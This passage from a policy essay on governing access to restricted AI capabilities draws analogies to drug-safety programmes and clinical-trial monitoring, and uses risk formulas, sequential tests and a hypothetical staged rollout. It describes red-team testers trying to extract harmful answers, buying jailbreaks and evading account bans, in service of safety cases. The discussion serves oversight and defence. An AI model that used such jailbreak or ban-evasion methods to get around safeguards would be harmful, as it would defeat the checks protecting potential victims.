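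The objection is strong, but it can overstate what loosening achieves. Clozapine has other serious side effects, many doctors have little experience with it, and regular blood tests are a nuisance even when no central system requires the results. The FDA expects these obstacles to remain. In a survey of 196 doctors who prescribed clozapine, 60% reported frequent delays because of the required tests, yet 68% thought the testing rules did more good than harm. The survey did not include doctors who disliked the programme enough to avoid the drug. *FDA Drops REMS, a Plan to Reduce Risk for CAR-T in CLL* (2025), from the patients' group CLL Society, welcomed the FDA's decision on CAR-T but expected little immediate effect, since the therapy is still costly and few hospitals offer it. An AI developer should likewise check what else prevents defenders from benefiting from a model. A faster application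 form will not make a hospital much safer if its security team has no staff to repair the flaws the model finds.

Regulators rarely know which part of a restriction is effective, but researchers can test the parts separately. The REMS for the abortion drug mifepristone requires patients to read and sign an agreement. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* describes a randomised trial in which patients who took a knowledge test after signing the agreement knew no more than patients who took the test before signing. The agreement did not seem to teach patients anything, though it may have other purposes.

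A developer could run comparable trials on its vetting. Suppose it suspects that requiring a client reference keeps out small security firms without stopping criminals. It could waive the reference for a random half of applicants and hire testers to send 100 false applications through each version, turning away any who succeeded before they used the model. If 12 false applications succeeded with the reference and 13 without it, while far more honest firms completed the shorter form, the developer would have good reason to drop the requirement. If the numbers were 12 and 40, the reference would be worth keeping. The FDA never ran such a test on clozapine's blood-test checks, so it had to end them without knowing how much they had helped.

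## Setting thresholds for widening and withdrawing access

A developer that decides what counts as good evidence only after seeing the results can usually find a reason to do what it already wanted. It could set its threshold in advance, but models change so fast that the threshold may not fit a few months later. People also disagree about whether withdrawing access should require as much evidence as widening it. Rough numerical estimates of the potential benefits and harms of wider access help clarify both issues.

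### Weighing benefit against loss

Let B be the monthly benefit of widening access and L the loss from one severe attack. Let p be the added chance of such an attack each month, meaning the chance that wider access causes one that would not otherwise have happened. The expected monthly loss is p × L, so widening is worthwhile when:

p × L < B, or p < B ÷ L

If access brings a monthly benefit of $10 million and could cause a loss of $10 billion, the limit on the risk of that loss is 1 in 1,000 a month. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 comparable months, or 250 years, without such a loss to establish from the record alone that the risk is below this limit. Developers are unlikely to keep a model and its safeguards unchanged for even one year.

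Both figures are rough, but better estimates would not make a record without incidents sufficient evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, uses the same $1 billion threshold for severe damage as California's SB 53. For a loss of that size, the limit rises to 1 in 100 a month, and the developer would still need 25 years without an incident. Developers therefore have to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes using attack tests and evidence of how much the model adds to attackers' abilities. Incidents after release can show that the estimate was too low, but confirming it from the deployment record would take too long to be useful.

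For frequent small harms, by contrast, a month or two of data can show whether to continue or tighten access, provided the developer has measured its detection rate. If each case of misuse costs its victim $20,000, a benefit of $10 million a month would outweigh up to 500 added cases a month. If the developer confirms 100 cases in the first month and knows that it catches 80% of cases, the total is about 125 and it can continue. If it catches only 5%, the total is about 2,000 and it should tighten access.

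The formula gives a dollar of benefit and a dollar of loss equal weight, even when the loss falls on people who gain nothing from the model. A government could reasonably demand a margin, such as a tenth of the calculated limit. It should also leave the developer's revenue out of B, or a company could justify more risk by raising its prices.

### A safety case that changes after release

To use the formula for rare catastrophes, a developer needs to turn the results of attack tests into a probability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through one way to do this for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The one in this paper covers novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying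 to cause large-scale harm.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that someone trying to misuse the model would need answered. The developer hires testers to try to get the model to answer them, and records how many requests each tester completes and how long it takes. It does not ban the testers' accounts, because constant bans would interrupt the search for weaknesses. Instead, it accounts for bans by adding time to the testers' scores, based on how long a separate team needs to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

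The developer then compares the world with and without the model:

added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

Safeguards lower the success rate by slowing attackers down. If a novice needs 100 answers and could get five a day from an unprotected model, the work takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the work takes 60, and many novices will give up first. Experts estimate how many by judging how long people would be willing to persist.

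As an invented example, suppose ten novices make an attempt each year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and 0.3% with the protected model. The model then adds ten times 0.2%, or 2%, to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, which is above the limit of 1 in 1,000 a month, or about 1.2% a year. If better safeguards cut the 0.3% to 0.2%, the added chance falls to 1% and the developer can release the model. If someone later publishes a jailbreak that raises the success rate to 1%, the added chance rises to 9%, and the developer has to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

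For this reason, the testers in the example keep working after release. They search the internet for new jailbreaks, and the developer buys some on black markets if a novice could afford them. The developer must act before the estimated risk crosses the limit, and has a month to do so. Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month was enough by simulating the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices who had just gained access still had a lot of work to do.

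That delay is the weak point for cybersecurity, because a criminal with a working exploit can attack the same day. The paper leaves such fast harms to future work. It also warns that the method is hard to apply where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, which is the main worry about skilled groups in biology. The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak does not attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is reported in the news.

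The paper calls its calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. In the example above, 30 attempts a year instead of ten would turn an acceptable 1% into an unacceptable 3%, and nobody knows the true number of attempts. The method is still better than an unexplained judgement that safeguards are "sufficient", because a critic can see which number to dispute. OpenAI has moved in this direction for another decision, whether to continue training a model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

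### Looking at the data more than once

After release, a developer will check its misuse figures every week or month, and each check could raise a false alarm. Statisticians often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If misuse has not changed and the developer applies this test to ten separate sets of data, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If it instead tests a growing record ten times, each check reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree and the chance is lower. That chance is still about 19%, nearly four times the intended 5%.

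The same error can make wider access look safe. If a developer checks every month whether misuse is low enough to admit more users, and admits them the first time it is, misuse may have been low that month only by chance.

Clinical trials have the same problem, because doctors want to stop early if a drug is clearly helping or harming patients. Sequential tests solve it by setting a stricter standard at each look than a single test would need. In 1977, the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same standard every time. With ten looks, a result counts only if chance would produce it no more than about 1% of the time, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a standard that starts very strict and relaxes later. With five looks, the threshold is about five in a million at the first and about 4% at the last. Trials often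 combine a strict standard for declaring that a drug works with a looser one for stopping because of harm.

US health agencies use a related test to monitor new vaccines. Each week, investigators compare the number of seizures or other events after vaccination with the number they would expect, and raise a signal if the accumulated evidence crosses a threshold they set in advance. Through this monitoring, they found extra fever-related seizures after a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. In 2008 the government's vaccine advisers stopped preferring it to separate injections.

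An AI developer could run a simple version. Suppose it normally confirms two serious cases of misuse a week and wants to know quickly if the rate doubles. It starts with a score of 1, doubles the score for every confirmed case, and multiplies it by 0.135 at the end of each week. (The multiplier is e⁻², because a doubled rate would bring two extra cases a week.) After four weeks with the usual eight cases, the score is about 0.09. With 16 cases, it is about 22. If the developer raises an alarm only when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often it checks the score. If misuse has doubled, the alarm will come after about a month on average.

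The developer has to raise the expected number of cases as it admits more users, or growth alone will set off the alarm. It also has to account for how many measures it tracks. If it tests 20 unrelated measures once, each at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dolin and colleagues recommend that medical AI be monitored with methods that control errors across many measures and remain valid whenever someone checks the data.

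Sequential tests, like the statistical screening of reports, are too slow for the worst harms. One confirmed attack on a power grid should justify withdrawing access before the score reaches 20.

### An independent monitoring board

In large clinical trials, an independent data monitoring board usually judges the early results. Its members, typically doctors and at least one statistician, have no stake in the outcome. They can see how patients in each group are faring, which the investigators and the sponsoring company cannot, and they recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. A charter written beforehand sets when they will review the data and what standard they will apply, though they may depart from it if other evidence gives them good reason. The company normally makes the final decision, but it would have to explain why it rejected the board's recommendation.

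A board for a restricted AI model could not work in quite the same way, because the developer runs the monitoring and sees the misuse first. But the board could keep secret which attacks are planted tests, so it would know the true detection rate before the monitoring staff did. It could also rule on disputed cases, so that a manager who wants to widen access could not quietly reclassify misuse as research. Its members would judge at every meeting whether the evidence meets the written condition for the next step, whereas the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI mostly study the models' own behaviour.

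Neither company has such a board for access decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide on deployment plans. Williams and Scurrell note that no independent evaluation body could contest the decisions to release, suspend and restore Anthropic's models in mid-2026. If written conditions for suspension had existed, a board could have told the public whether the Amazon bypass met any of them.

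### What the developers' frameworks commit to

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Neither contains a number that would trigger wider access or its withdrawal.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Under the policy, Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. It may still loosen a filter that is well above this minimum, as it did with Fable 5's biology filter in August. When safeguards differ from those in an earlier report, the company will report noteworthy changes and try hard to ensure that lasting ones do not significantly increase risk. The policy's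 four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks, although most disputes over access in 2026 were about cybersecurity.

OpenAI's governance framework comes closer to a rule for withdrawal. Before deploying a model, OpenAI documents why the risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". It decides at least every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, and will update sooner if a serious incident, or a change in how people use the model, materially undermines the justification. These requirements are sensible, but the framework does not list the conditions for any model. If OpenAI published the conditions when it released a model, outsiders could later check whether any had been met.

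The launch of Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, shows how vague the criteria for widening access can be. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first and Daybreak Blue users later. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would expand access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". A tester could not tell from that phrase whether OpenAI was waiting for fewer false positives, a month without misuse or something else.

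Anthropic's history helps explain why companies avoid fixed triggers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's public history of the policy (2026) records that in 2024 the company finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the short interval had led to rushed work and doubled the interval to six months. That year it also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

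Competition is the other reason. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep its own risk acceptable whatever its rivals did, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. It can still pause whenever it chooses. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

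These are good reasons not to fix a particular test for years, but weaker reasons to leave the standard open. Ziosi and colleagues explain that in established risk management, organisations set the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they analyse the risks. A developer could likewise fix the highest added risk it will accept, the false alarm rate, the shortest period of observation and the people who decide. It could still replace an outdated test, as long as it announced the change before seeing the new results. A three-day delay would then be a minor breach that the developer could report without abandoning the rule.

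### A staged plan, as an illustration

The plan below is hypothetical and is not any developer's policy. It covers one restricted capability, searching compiled programs for flaws, and assumes that the model and its safeguards don't change. "The board" refers to an independent monitoring board like those used in clinical trials.

| Step and users | Measures | Minimum observation | Condition to advance | Event that pauses access | Who decides to advance |
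|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hired testers | Time to break the safeguards; planted attacks caught | 1 month and 50 planted attacks | Staff catch at least 45, and the estimated added risk of a severe attack is below 1 in 1,000 a month | Testers find a universal jailbreak | Head of safety |
| 2. 200 vetted organisations | Confirmed misuse; stolen accounts; flaws repaired | 6 months | No organisation misuses the capability | A user attacks an outside system | Head of safety and the board |
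| 3. 2,000 vetted organisations | The same, plus a weekly misuse score | 6 months | At most three organisations misuse it | The misuse score reaches 20 | Chief executive and the board |
| 4. 30,000 randomly chosen public accounts | The same, plus 50 new planted attacks | 6 months | At most two accounts misuse it | Staff catch 34 or fewer of the new attacks | Chief executive and the board |

Any event that triggers a pause at one step also triggers a pause at later steps, and the developer re-estimates severe risk before each advance. It checks the conditions for advancing only once per period, at the end, so that it cannot pick a month when the results happened to be good. Any senior member of the monitoring staff can pause access immediately, but only the board can approve reopening it.

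If staff catch 45 of 50 planted attacks, the developer can be 95% confident that they catch at least 80% of such attacks. At that detection rate, detecting no misuse in step 2 would indicate that less than about 1.9% of organisations misuse the capability. Detecting three cases in step 3 would indicate that less than about 0.5% do.

For step 4, suppose that full release would reach 100 million people, each case of misuse would cost $2,000, and the benefit would be $10 million a month. Two detected cases among the 30,000 accounts are compatible with up to about 26,000 cases in the six months after full release, which would cost roughly $9 million a month. A third detected case would raise the possible cost to about $11 million a month, more than the benefit.

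Staff must catch at least 45 of the planted attacks for access to widen, and access is paused if they catch fewer than 35. If they catch between 35 and 44, access stays as it is and the board orders another test. With a single pass mark of 45, staff who catch 90% of attacks on average would fail more than a third of the time by chance, and the developer would keep opening and closing access for no good reason.

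The plan's main weakness is that it takes at least 19 months, far longer than a model now stays current. The developer would have to keep the trial accounts on an older model or carry over part of their record to a newer one. The board should also reconsider the plan if a downloadable model gains the same ability, since waiting would then protect fewer people.

### Whether closing should need less proof

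The case for requiring less evidence to withdraw access than to widen it is that a developer can restore access after a needless pause but cannot take back an exploit that a criminal has already written. The benefit-to-loss rule supports the same conclusion without any special preference for caution. If the limit on risk is 1 in 1,000 a month, a developer needs strong evidence to show that the risk is lower, but even a doubtful report may be enough to raise a sensible estimate above the limit.

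For example, a two-week pause that forgoes $5 million in benefits is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a $10 billion loss. Suppose a new jailbreak report has a 5% chance of being genuine, and a genuine one would have a 2% chance of leading to such a loss within two weeks. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000, so the developer should pause even though the report is probably false. American health officials reasoned similarly when they postponed RotaShield vaccinations after 15 reports.

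Opponents can object that the calculation changes when weak reports keep arriving. Twelve a year, each followed by a two-week pause, would keep the model closed for almost half the year. People would also learn to exploit the rule. A rival could submit exaggerated reports to disrupt a competitor's sales, and a criminal gang could do the same to deprive defenders of a tool just before an attack. If such abuse reduced the share of weak reports that are genuine from 5% to 1%, the expected loss from ignoring one would fall to $2 million, less than the cost of the pause.

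A pause can also cause irreversible harm. If a hospital's security team loses access for two weeks and criminals exploit a flaw that the team would have repaired, restoring access afterward does not help the patients. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders are in a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give them an advantage over attackers. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, since Fortune describes sales to defenders as a critical revenue stream for it, but the argument does not depend on OpenAI's motives. OpenAI also conceded that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), so even justified restrictions can hinder defenders.

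The objections support limiting pauses more than they support requiring full proof before a pause begins. A developer can often check a reported jailbreak within minutes by trying to reproduce it, which rules out most false reports before anyone loses access. It can also block only the affected capability. If the report concerns only the public safeguards, it can exempt vetted defenders from the pause, although the June order made no such exemption.

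A time limit on pauses would also help. A pause might lapse after 72 hours unless the board renewed it, and after two weeks unless the developer or government published at least a summary of the evidence. This would give investigators time to examine a frightening report without letting a weak one keep a model closed indefinitely. A longer closure harms defenders more, so continuing it should require stronger evidence.
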